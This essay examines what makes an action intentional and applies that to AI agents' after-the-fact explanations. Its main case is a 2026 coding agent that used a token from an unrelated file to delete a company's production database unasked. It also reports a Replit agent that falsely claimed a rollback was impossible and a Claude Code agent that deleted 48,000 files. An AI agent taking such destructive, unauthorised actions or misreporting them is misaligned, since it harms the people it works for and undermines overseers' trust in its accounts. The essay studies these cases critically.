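# Whether AI systems act intentionally, and what their after-the-fact explanations show

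## What it is to act intentionally, and how we test it in people

An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose and for a reason, not something that happens to the agent or that it does by accident. People normally climb a stair intentionally and trip on it by accident. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about how to draw this distinction, and courts and employers rely on it when they decide how much blame someone deserves. Companies now let language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run commands and change files, and sometimes one of these systems destroys or breaks into something nobody told it to touch. People then want to know whether it did so on purpose. Often they ask the system, and it generates a fluent first-person answer that gives reasons.

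An answer of that kind is a post-hoc explanation, which is any explanation given after the act, whether by the agent or by someone else analyzing it. Its value depends a good deal on what an intentional action is. Philosophers and psychologists have only partly worked that out, and they have done so by studying people.

Psychologists use "intentionality" for whatever makes an act intentional, but philosophers also use it for aboutness, the property that a thought or a sentence has of being about something. A notice saying that a bank closes at five is about the bank, but the notice does nothing on purpose. A person who keeps remembering an embarrassing dinner has thoughts about the dinner without having them on purpose. Whether a language model's words are about anything is therefore a different question from whether it produces them intentionally.

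Even the vocabulary of purpose covers several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention lists intention for the future (meaning to finish an article by the end of the month), the intention with which someone acts (typing in order to write an introduction) and intentional action itself (typing on purpose). Much of the philosophy of intention is an attempt to explain how these are related.

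### The man at the pump

The modern discussion of intentional action goes back to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off a table may say "because I was startled", which gives a cause of the movement but not a reason for acting. A person can also reject the question by replying "I did not know I was doing that", or by saying that the movement was involuntary, like the jerk that muscles sometimes give as a person falls asleep. Someone who answers "for no particular reason" does not reject the question, because they accept that they acted intentionally, even though they have no further reason to give.

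Her central example is a man pumping water that somebody has poisoned into the cistern of a house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry retells a version in which the man knows about the poison and wants the inhabitants dead, because he thinks their deaths will help to bring world peace. If he is asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he says that he is operating the pump. If he is asked why he is doing that, he says that he is pumping water to the house, and if asked why again, that he is poisoning the people inside. Each answer describes the same act more broadly, and he acts intentionally under every one of these descriptions. Other descriptions of him are also true. He is contracting certain muscles, and perhaps the handle clicks in the rhythm of a tune. If he has never noticed the rhythm, he can say so, and then he is not tapping it out intentionally.

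An act is intentional only under a description. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Oedipus intentionally strikes a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally strikes his father. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* gives the example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but doesn't know that it is Smith's plank. Similarly, an engineer who types one command may be freeing disk space and also erasing the only copy of a customer's records. We can't say whether she did it on purpose until we know which of these "it" refers to.

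Whether an act is intentional under a given description depends on the agent's knowledge. A person has to look at a blackboard to find out what someone else is writing there, but she knows what she is writing herself without looking. Anscombe called this knowledge of one's own actions without observation "practical knowledge". She illustrated it with a man who buys things from a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective has made a mistake in writing it, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the list may be fine and the mistake is in what he did. An agent's knowledge of her own action, like the shopper's list, sets the standard the act has to meet. This is part of what Anscombe meant when she borrowed from Aquinas the phrase that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands".

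The questions bring out an order of means and ends in what the man at the pump does. They do not reconstruct what went through his mind, and he need not have recited a chain of reasons to himself. Anscombe spoke of the "absurdity" of setting such reasoning out in full. She also held that calling an act intentional does not mention an extra feature that attaches to it at the time, so her account does not help anyone who hopes to settle the matter by finding an inner moment of intending.

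Anscombe was just as wary of relying only on the agent's word. Suppose the man knows about the poison and says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping". By her definition he is not poisoning the household intentionally, but she immediately asked whether a man can determine what his intentions are just by saying what they are. Observers, in any case, seldom wait for the agent's account before judging what he intends. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* notes, in discussing her early pages, that someone who describes what a person is doing will usually produce a list of his intentional actions.

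### Reasons that cause, and causes that go astray

The philosopher Donald Davidson agreed that actions are intentional under descriptions, and that a reason shows what the agent saw in acting. But he thought this didn't explain what it means to act because of a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action illustrates the problem with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes he can get one there. Either desire, with its matching belief, makes sense of the trip, but suppose Larry went for the haircut and not the soda. Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that the difference is causal, which here means that the desire for a haircut and its matching belief caused Larry to go, and the desire for soda did not. Philosophers who reject causal accounts have since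 needed another way to distinguish the reason a person acted on from a reason the person merely had.

If Davidson is right, Larry's case shows that an agent can sincerely give the wrong explanation of its action after the event. Larry could say that he visited Gus because he wanted a soda. He did want one, and that is a sensible reason to visit Gus and fits everything he did. But the explanation would be wrong, because his desire for a soda played no part in getting him there.

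Causation on its own is not enough either, as Davidson saw. In one of his examples, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both, and the thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His desire and belief caused the very movement they gave him reason to make, but he did not let go on purpose. This is the problem of deviant causes. The deviation can also occur between the movement and its result. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

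Philosophers have proposed many repairs. Some require the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who was letting go on purpose would have opened his hand differently if the rope had been sticky, and would have changed what he was doing if he had realised that a safety latch still tied him to the other man. Harry Frankfurt thought it a mistake to look only at what comes before the movement, since an agent guides an intentional action while it is happening. In the case of the pigs, the killing did not follow the killer's plan, so requiring an intentional action to follow the agent's plan would exclude it. No proposal has won general agreement, but sensitivity is the most useful to an investigator, because an outsider can check it by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour adjusts as the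 supposed aim requires.

Some of Davidson's opponents use the same sort of check. They hold that an explanation by reasons cites a purpose and not a prior cause, but they too need to say which of several purposes was the real one. They say that if Mary ate the asparagus because it was healthy and not because it was delicious, she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bland, and would not have eaten it if it had not been healthy.

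### Plans and predictions

Davidson's examples are mostly quick actions, like flicking a switch. But much of what people do takes days or months, and Michael Bratman argued from the 1980s on that this calls for a different picture, in which an intention is part of a plan. Suppose someone can afford one holiday and thinks Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally good. Forming the intention to go to Daytona Beach settles where she will go, and she then has to decide how long to stay, which hotel to use and what to do there. Her intention can guide these decisions only if it resists reconsideration, and she has to intend the means as well as the end. On Bratman's account, observers can therefore look for preparations that would be pointless without the plan, and for whether the person drops options that clash with it.

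Daniel Dennett gave the observer a much larger role. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he described a strategy for predicting how things will behave. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Anyone who plays against a chess computer does this, since predicting its moves from its circuits would take far too long. Dennett claimed that if the strategy predicts a system's behavior reliably and over a wide range, the system really does have beliefs, desires and intentions, and there is no further inner fact to discover. Critics object that a machine that looked up every response in an astronomically large table could be just as predictable without weighing any options. Dennett thought the patterns the strategy picks out were real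 enough for the purpose, because an observer who tracked only the atoms would miss them.

These views give an agent's own account of an action different roles. On Dennett's view, it has no special standing and is one more piece of behaviour to predict. For Davidson, it is a report of what caused the action, so it can be honest and wrong. Anscombe gives it the largest role, because she holds that an agent who sincerely did not know he was doing something was not doing it intentionally.

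### What a "reason" can be

People who ask for "the reason" for an act may be asking for different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry distinguishes three kinds of reason. A justifying reason, usually called a "normative reason" in the literature, counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which the agent acted. A third kind explains an act without justifying it or being what the agent acted on.

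Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour. If ministers introduce it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, their motivating reason is personal profit. A press release about obesity would then correctly describe a benefit of the tax but mislead readers about why ministers introduced it.

The considerations a person acts on can also differ from the facts that explain the action, as Othello's case shows. He kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, but she has been faithful, so nothing justifies the killing. An onlooker will explain it, correctly, by saying that he was jealous or that he believed Iago's story. Othello weighed neither of these in favour of killing her, because he was thinking about her conduct rather than his own state of mind.

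Explanations given after the event can easily confuse these kinds of reason. An agent pressed to say why it acted may offer whatever best justifies the act. An engineer examining a machine will tend to give a merely explanatory reason, such as a fault or a setting. Only a motivating reason answers Anscombe's "Why?". Philosophers dispute whether a motivating reason is a mental state (Othello's belief in the infidelity) or the thing believed (the infidelity itself). On either view, the reason must have been part of how the agent saw the situation when it acted.

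### What ordinary people require

Psychologists have studied the concept by asking laypeople to apply it. Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, describes a series of studies he ran with Joshua Knobe. In the first, participants judged how intentional each of 20 briefly described behaviours was. They agreed almost perfectly (a reliability of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1), whether or not they had been given a definition. Chandrashekar, in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, reports two replications, with 46 and 817 participants, which again found high agreement and no evidence that a definition mattered. People who took the actor's perspective rated the behaviours as more intentional on average than people who took the observer's.

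In the next study, participants said in their own words what it means to do something intentionally. They reliably mentioned a desire for an outcome, a belief that the behaviour would lead to it, an intention to perform the behaviour, and awareness of performing it. A fifth requirement, skill, emerged only when they judged particular cases. They would say that an agent had intentionally made a flipped penny land on heads only if they had enough evidence that he had learned how to do it. The Psychologist gives the extreme case of someone who wants to win the lottery, intends to, believes that she will, and then wins. People still do not normally say that she won intentionally.

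The moral qualities of a behaviour also strongly influence whether people call it intentional, as Knobe (2003) found in four experiments reported in *Intentional Action in Folk Psychology*. When members of the public judge whether a damaging act was intentional, their judgment may therefore reflect both the damage and the evidence about the agent.

Malle also found that people explain intentional behaviour by giving reasons and unintentional behaviour by giving causes. One group's ratings of how intentional 20 behaviours were closely predicted which kind of explanation a second group gave (a correlation of 0.93). Malle then tested the reverse by attaching either a reason or a cause to two ambiguous behaviours, "Anne drove above the speed limit" and "Vince interrupted his mother". Participants judged the same behaviour intentional when they read a reason for it and unintentional when they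 read a cause. Explaining a behaviour with reasons can therefore make it seem intentional. A machine that has learned to explain its output by giving reasons will seem more intentional as a result, whether or not the reasons are true.

### Asking the agent, and checking the answer

We can find out whether an agent did something on purpose in two broad ways. The first-person test relies on what the agent can say about what it was doing and why. The third-person test relies on evidence available to others, such as behaviour, records, experiments or measurements of what happened inside the agent.

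In daily life, people begin by asking the actor for reasons. Malle explains that this is reasonable because a reason can explain an intentional act only if the actor was at least dimly aware of it at the time, and people presume that actors know these reasons while observers have to infer them. He calls the result a sort of sovereignty, which actors can abuse. A schoolboy who has started a fight may give the reasons most likely to appease his teachers, so listeners check what they are told. When Anne says that she went to the kitchen to get water for Ben's plants, Ben can ask when she started caring about his plants, point out that they aren't dry, or ask who waters plants at four in the morning. Each reply is a small third-person test, because it checks her answer against a fact that doesn't depend on her word.

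Even an honest answer can be wrong about why a person acted, because people also confabulate, which means they sincerely give an explanation made up after the event that does not report what produced the act. In experiments, people have explained choices they never made. Peter Carruthers uses evidence of this general kind to argue for a radical view, that people know their own actions through the same processes by which they know other people's, but with more evidence. If that is right, a person who answers "Why?" is partly running a third-person test on herself. His opponents reply that this would make people spectators of their own lives, and that deciding to cross a road does not seem that way to the person crossing it.

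### Acting without knowing

A more basic difficulty for the first-person test is that an agent may act intentionally without the knowledge the test requires. Davidson's example is a man who presses hard as he writes on a pad, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. The man does not know, or even believe with any confidence, that he is succeeding. Davidson says that if he is in fact making ten legible copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally.

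Anscombe's defenders answer that the example combines two different situations. Normally the man can check the result and make five more copies if only five are legible. In that case he does know that he is making ten copies, much as a woman knows that she is crossing the street even though something may stop her halfway. If instead he has only one attempt and cannot tell how it is going, his success is largely luck and therefore, they argue, not intentional action. Michael Thompson compares this second case to buying a lottery ticket, and Will Small compares it to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile.

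Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, offer a case that is harder to dismiss as luck. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols got 212 hits and batted .359, which means that he got a base hit in about 36 of every 100 official attempts, when the average was .263. His higher rate came from control built up over years of practice, and it would be strange to say that he never got a hit on purpose. But he failed nearly two times in three, so in most cases he does not seem to have known, as he swung, that he was getting a hit. Shepherd and Carter conclude that intentional action is compatible with more nearby failure than knowledge is. They find the same pattern in everyday actions, such as when a cook tries to crack an egg without letting any run down the side of the bowl and manages it some of the time.

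Anscombeans reply that practical knowledge concerns an act still in progress and is not an ordinary belief with a success rate. On Small's version, the agent knows what he is doing because he understands how the parts of his action combine to bring about the whole, so that success will be no accident and failure will be "some accident". Frost, another follower of Anscombe, treats practical knowledge as a capacity that people can exercise perfectly or imperfectly. Shepherd and Carter answer that a batter can judge the pitch correctly, swing well, make no mistake, and still hit the ball to a fielder. This is no accident either, since such outs are an ordinary part of the game. Carlotta Pavese has suggested a weaker condition, roughly that the agent must know that success is likely enough. Shepherd and Carter respond with the example of Ticha, a good basketball player who underrates herself.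 She thinks she has a 25 percent chance of scoring when it is really 50 percent, and she scores. It still seems that she scored on purpose, even though her belief about her chances was false.

John Schwenkler, who wrote a book on Anscombe, concedes that her claim does not hold in every case, but he calls the exceptions "decidedly unusual". That seems too optimistic, given how much people do every day with only a moderate chance of success. A weaker claim is easier to defend. Pujols knows that he is swinging a bat and what he is trying to do. Davidson himself thought that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description under which it is intentional, and Shepherd and Carter's argument does not rule that out. So an agent's report is better evidence of what it was trying to do than of what it was succeeding in doing.

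### Animals, which cannot answer

A cat that creeps towards a tree to catch a bird is taking a means to an end, but it cannot tell us why it is doing so. Davidson concluded that animals do not act intentionally. Acting intentionally means acting for a reason, which requires beliefs. He argued that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, and he assumed that animals lack that concept. Few philosophers now agree with him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action describes scepticism about animal agency as "moribund". One reason is that it is hard to see how infants could grow into full agents if they began with no agency at all. Another is that people do many things intentionally out of habit, without deliberating or thinking about their own thoughts. Anscombe also appears to have held that animals act intentionally, although they cannot express intentions.

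Whether animals act for reasons is more contested. Hans-Johann Glock thinks that some do. If reasons are facts about the world, such as the presence of food behind a door, then a chimpanzee can be sensitive to them without having thoughts about its own mind. Maria Alvarez also takes reasons to be facts, but she requires more of the agent. She holds that an animal may have a purpose, but that to act for a reason an agent must be able to treat a fact as a reason and reason from it. If Glock is right, answering "Why?" is one way to show a reason but isn't required for having one, and the first-person test will miss every agent that acts for reasons but cannot talk.

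### How a language model comes to answer

Language models present the reverse problem, because they can always produce an explanation, but it is unclear what underlies it. Some philosophers argue that no machine can act at all, but the models work the same way whether or not that is true.

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A small program selects one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds. Developers first train the network to predict an enormous body of writing, then train it further to respond as a helpful assistant would and to succeed at tasks. The numbers that training sets inside the network normally stay fixed during a conversation,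 but the context changes. The context is the text the network takes as input, which consists of the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and whatever the model has produced so far. Many current models also write out reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is generated in the same way as other text, and it influences what comes after it because it becomes part of the context.

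An AI agent is a language model with tools. A surrounding program scans the model's output for commands in a predefined format, carries them out, and adds the results to the context. The model then continues from there, and this loop can run for hours. When the context grows too long, the program may cut the oldest part or replace it with a summary. Some products also discard the model's written reasoning from earlier turns.

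Suppose an agent has deleted a folder and the user asks why. The question is added to the end of the record, and the network generates an answer token by token, as it does for any other text. It has no separate record of its motives to look up. Some of the earlier computation is still available, because for every token still in the context the network recomputes or caches the intermediate values from when it first processed that token, and later steps can use them. Whether models use these values to report on themselves has to be established by experiment. They don't need to, because the commands, the results and any surviving reasoning are usually enough to build a plausible answer, as a colleague could from the log. A different model that never ran a command, if given the same record and question, will usually also explain in the first person why it deleted the folder.

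## A coding agent that deleted a company's database and then explained why

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why it had done this. The next day he described the deletion and quoted the agent's answer in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

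The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship language model. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them, when it found that some login details didn't match what a service expected. PocketOS kept its data with a cloud provider called Railway. The agent found an API token, which works as a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a Railway volume, a kind of virtual disk. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know that it also gave permission to delete storage.

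The agent then sent Railway one request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live production database that PocketOS's customers depended on, and the backups Railway had stored with it. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

### How much data PocketOS lost

Reports of the damage differ mainly because they describe different days. When Crane wrote his post on Saturday, people were arriving to pick up cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup he could restore was three months old, and he had spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* therefore estimated the loss at three months of data. Live Science's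 *'I violated every principle I was given'* also described the missing reservations and did not mention a recovery.

But Railway did have a backup. Good Morning America (2026) reported that Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, later confirmed that his team had restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any backups. The backups had looked unavailable on screen because the agent used an older route into Railway's system. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS is running again "with all their data", while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says, slightly more cautiously,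 "apparently in full". The evidence that the recovery was complete comes largely from Railway, but Crane, who had publicly attacked the company a day earlier, also said it had recovered the data. The best-supported account is that PocketOS lost about three months of records for roughly two days and then got them back.

### What the agent wrote

Crane paraphrases his question, saying he asked the agent "why it did it", and quotes its full reply. The reply opens with a rule against guessing, written in capital letters and containing a swear word. The agent wrote that it had broken this rule by guessing that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, without checking whether different environments shared the volume's ID or reading Railway's documentation. It quoted another rule, against running destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks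 for them. It said that Crane had never asked it to delete anything, and that it had decided on its own to do so to "fix" the credential mismatch, when it should have asked him first or found a safer solution. It ended with a list of four failings, introduced by the words "I violated every principle I was given".

Crane treats the agent's reply as testimony, "the agent on the record, in writing". But the reply mixes four kinds of statement, and someone who had never looked inside the model could have written some of them from the log of the agent's commands and their results.

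| Kind of statement | What the agent wrote | Could someone else have written it from the log and the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| What it did and failed to do | It ran a destructive command that nobody had requested, and it did not check the volume or read the documentation | Yes |
| What it believed | Deleting the volume would affect only staging | Only as an inference |
| What the deletion was for | Fixing the credential mismatch | Only as an inference, though the order of events supports it |
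| Self-reproach | It should have asked first, and it violated every principle | Yes, by comparing the log with the rules |

The statements about what the agent did are the easiest to check, because a complete log would list every command it ran and every page of documentation it opened. Gizmodo observes that the capitalised lines are apparently instructions the agent had received, and Crane confirms that the rules in the reply are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. The model could therefore copy the rules from its context, so quoting them accurately afterwards doesn't show that they affected what it did before the deletion.

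The agent's self-reproach goes further than its rules do. The rule it quotes at length covers git commands, but it deleted the volume without using git. It applies the rule anyway by calling the deletion "far worse than a force push", a git command that can overwrite other people's work. It also calls deleting a database volume irreversible, which in this case it wasn't. Even where the self-reproach is fair, as when the agent writes that it should have asked first, it only measures the act against a standard and contains no information about what led to it.

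Whether the agent believed it was touching only staging matters most for whether it meant to do the damage, and this is much harder to check. When the agent answered, it had to explain how a staging task had destroyed a production database, and anyone trying to explain that would soon suppose that the agent had held this belief. An engineer could easily have believed this, because Abdelwahab himself describes Railway's environments as separate, so that an action in one does not affect another.

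There are two possible explanations for the agent's sentence. Perhaps the model's computation before the call represented the volume as belonging only to staging, and the model would not have produced the command otherwise. Or perhaps nothing in that computation concerned what the deletion would affect, and the "guess" first appeared in the reply, after the damage had shown what a careful engineer would have checked. Someone who finds a shop closed may likewise say "I assumed it would be open" when the question never crossed their mind. Abdelwahab, writing about agents in general, allows for both possibilities when he says that an agent often doesn't know that production and staging mean different things, "or has a model of it that's wrong".

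Some outside evidence supports the purpose the agent gave. The agent encountered the mismatch, found a token and used it on Railway. If it was searching for the token, as Crane says, the search would make little sense unless it already meant to do something on Railway. But Crane's statement that the agent was trying to fix the mismatch may not be independent evidence. He may have taken it from the agent's reply, because his narrative uses almost the same words, including the quotation marks around "fix". If so, news reports that repeat his narrative are also repeating the agent's account. Crane was also writing during a crisis, and his post contradicts itself at least once. It quotes a public reply from Railway's chief executive but later complains that the chief executive has not responded publicly.

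Neither man explains how deleting a volume would fix a credential mismatch. Developers sometimes wipe a test database so that it restarts with new login details, and the agent's output may have followed that pattern. Abdelwahab says only that the agent decided deletion was "a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated". In his next sentence he gives a different kind of explanation, that a "next word predictor" will do what a next word predictor does. Malle's participants took reasons as a sign of intention and causes as a sign of its absence. Readers like them would think the first sentence described a deliberate act and the second a malfunction. The model also produced all of its harmless work by predicting the next word, so next-word prediction can't explain why it deleted a volume this time.

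### What the agent meant to do, on its own account

Even if an AI agent can do things intentionally, whether it deleted the database on purpose depends on how we describe what it did.

There is a strong case that the agent called the deletion command intentionally. The command is named for its effect, and the request contained a working token and a valid volume ID, so the call is hard to explain as a slip. The agent also wrote that it had decided on its own to delete the volume.

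It is less clear whether the agent intentionally deleted a staging volume, because nobody can intentionally do something they don't do. Abdelwahab calls the volume a production volume. The reply suggests that staging and production may have shared it, in which case the agent intentionally deleted a staging volume. Otherwise, the agent was trying to delete a staging volume and deleted something else.

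The agent also deleted the production data, but by its own account it did not do so intentionally. If it believed the deletion was limited to staging, it was not aiming at the live database, nor had it accepted losing that database for the sake of a quick fix. Oedipus likewise did not know that the man he struck was his father. Asked Anscombe's question, "Why did you delete our production data?", the agent would reject it by answering, "I did not know I was doing that". Its actual reply comes close to this, listing among its failings "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it".

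One could also say that the agent broke its instructions. Crane writes that it explained which safety rules it "ignored", a word that suggests it noticed the rules and went ahead anyway. The agent's own word was "violated", and a person can violate a rule by defying it or by forgetting it. The rules were presumably in the context when the model generated the command, but a model's output doesn't always reflect everything in its context. The reply doesn't indicate whether the agent took the rules into account.

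The agent admitted that it deleted the database and that it was careless, but it did not admit that it meant to destroy the company's data. Courts draw the same distinction when a driver admits to killing someone through carelessness but denies wanting to hurt them. Readers of the headlines could easily miss this distinction because, as Knobe found, the moral qualities of an act influence whether people call it intentional.

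The agent's account could be wrong. Its claim about what it believed clears it of wanting to destroy the data, but the log alone can't confirm that claim. The excuse would look much weaker if the log showed that the agent had read, before the call, that the volume held production data. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions any such evidence.

### How to test the explanation

The most direct evidence would be reasoning that the model wrote before it sent the command. If it had written then that the volume belonged to staging and that wiping it would clear the mismatch, hindsight could not have produced that reasoning. The reasoning would still need checking, since what a model writes does not always reflect what determines its output, but it would be far better evidence than an explanation the agent wrote after learning of the damage.

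Crane's post contains no such reasoning, and neither does Abdelwahab's article. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. According to ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, Crane later shared his screen and walked the company through the incident on video, which may show more of the log. But even a complete Cursor log might not have contained everything the model wrote. In the Cursor forum thread *Transcripts no longer exported in full*, someone writing as a Cursor staff member says that for models with extended reasoning, Cursor receives only a summary from the model's provider and shows users that summary.

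Repeated runs could test the explanation in another way. An investigator would rebuild the situation just before the call, with a harmless imitation of Railway's system, and let the model continue from there many times. Many runs are necessary because the deletion may happen in only a small fraction of them. The investigator would then change one thing at a time:

- Remove the credential mismatch. If the model still deletes the volume about as often, the deletion was probably not for fixing the mismatch.
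- Add a line to the context saying that production uses the same volume. If the deletions nearly stop, the model's behaviour is sensitive to the harm, as the agent's account would lead us to expect. If they continue at the same rate, the supposed belief about staging made little difference.
- Offer an easy repair that deletes nothing. If the model takes it, that fits an agent whose aim was to fix the mismatch.

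These runs can show whether the information in the warning would have changed the outcome, but not whether the model held a false belief in the original run or no belief at all. A model that wrongly believed the volume belonged only to staging would stop when it read the warning, and so might a model that had never considered the question.

To get closer to that, the investigator could stop some of the runs just before the call and ask the model what the command will delete. The model would have to answer without knowing about the damage, though the question might prompt a thought it didn't have in the original run. The investigator could also give the log and the rules to a different model and ask it to explain the deletion as if it had been the agent. If it made the same guess about staging and the same apology, the original reply would give us no reason to think the agent had drawn on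 anything beyond the log and the rules. The agent's explanation might still be true, but we would have learned nothing from it that we could not have guessed from the log.

Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports any such runs. Without them, or a record of the agent's reasoning from before the call, its explanation is a plausible hypothesis about its own behaviour. There is good evidence for what it says it did, some evidence for its stated purpose from the order of events, and almost none for its stated belief apart from the explanation itself.

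### Two other deletions

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, also deleted a production database. According to HackerNoon, a site that publishes articles by outside contributors, the agent then falsely claimed that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier state. People could check this claim by attempting a rollback, without knowing anything about the agent's motives.

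HackerNoon describes the episode as an attempted cover-up. That is a claim about intention, and the agent's false statement alone doesn't establish it. Crane also made a false statement when he wrote that three months of reservations were "gone", but nobody would call that a cover-up, because he couldn't see the backups that Railway still held. To show that the Replit agent was hiding something, an investigator would need evidence that it had information about a working rollback when it denied that one existed.

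A more recent case involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that it deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* adds the word "allegedly" to the same story. "I broke something" describes what the agent did, and the apology expresses self-reproach. The PocketOS agent did both too, but it also named a belief and a purpose, which investigators could test. A person can say "I broke something" after dropping a vase or throwing it, so the phrase doesn't show whether Claude Code was trying to delete those files.

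## People and language models that defend choices they did not make

The PocketOS agent may have explained its deletion by citing a belief that the model never had. People sometimes do the same, and psychologists have shown this by arranging choices in which the experimenter knows something that the chooser doesn't. People who make up an explanation were often still acting on purpose, so a made-up explanation from an AI system doesn't by itself show that the system acted without a purpose. The strength of this argument depends on what exactly people get wrong when they explain their choices.

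### Stockings, faces and a shovel

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

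Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it. In another of their studies, participants learned pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For instance, learning "ocean" and "moon" might make someone more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the rate of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the participants could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they gave explanations such as "My mother uses Tide". Other people, who had only read a description of the study, judged how likely each pair was to affect the answers. Their judgments tended to agree with the participants' reports, and neither matched the real effects. When an outsider gives the same explanation as a participant, we needn't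 assume that the participant has inside knowledge. The same reasoning would apply if a second model, working from the log, gave the same explanation for the PocketOS deletion as the first.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have suspected that position mattered and kept quiet to avoid looking foolish. They also accepted that people explain themselves correctly when the real influence is noticeable and looks like a plausible cause, though they thought that even then people were applying a theory that happened to be right. Other psychologists soon objected that the two had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report.

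*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, questions whether the stockings study was about introspection at all. It argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the deciding itself. Position was a cause of the choice, but no shopper weighed it as a reason for choosing a pair. A shopper who said that her pair was the finest may have accurately reported how the stockings struck her, even if they struck her that way because of where they lay. Like Othello, she would be wrong about the facts but right about the consideration she acted on.

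An experiment with photographs is harder to explain away. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed. Participants missed swaps between very different faces about as often as swaps between similar ones.

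Raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations for swapped faces could only be about the new face. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Others could only be about the original face, such as "because she smiled", said of a woman who looks solemn in the swapped photograph. According to an article on The Psychologist's website, Johansson told the Research Digest that the interviews also ruled out that people had noticed the swap but were afraid to mention it.

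Since explanations sounded alike whether or not the faces had been swapped, Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reporting is what needs arguing for. They call this a radical reading, and their experiment doesn't establish it. When the faces weren't swapped, they had no independent way to know why someone preferred one, so they couldn't tell whether those explanations were true.

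The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found a more extreme version in split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Experimenters can show a picture to one half of such a patient's brain without the other half receiving it, and usually only the left half can speak. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* recounts the best-known case. The patient's left half saw a chicken claw and his right half saw a snow scene. He pointed to a picture of a chicken with his right hand, which the left half controls, and to a shovel with his left hand. When the experimenter asked why, he said that the chicken matched the claw and that the shovel was for cleaning out the shed where chickens are kept. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a patient who stood up after only his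 right half received the instruction to stand, and who said he needed to stretch.

The half of the patient's brain that controls speech had no information about the snow, so he had to explain the shovel much as an onlooker would. But a shovel goes with snow, which is good evidence that he, or at least the right half of his brain, was following the instructions when he picked it. The experimenters had this evidence because they knew what each half had been shown. His own explanation would have misled them. Patients don't always produce such a neat story. In *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, a patient called Joe draws a cowboy hat with his left hand after the right half of his brain was shown the word "Texas", and his comments show no insight into why he drew it.

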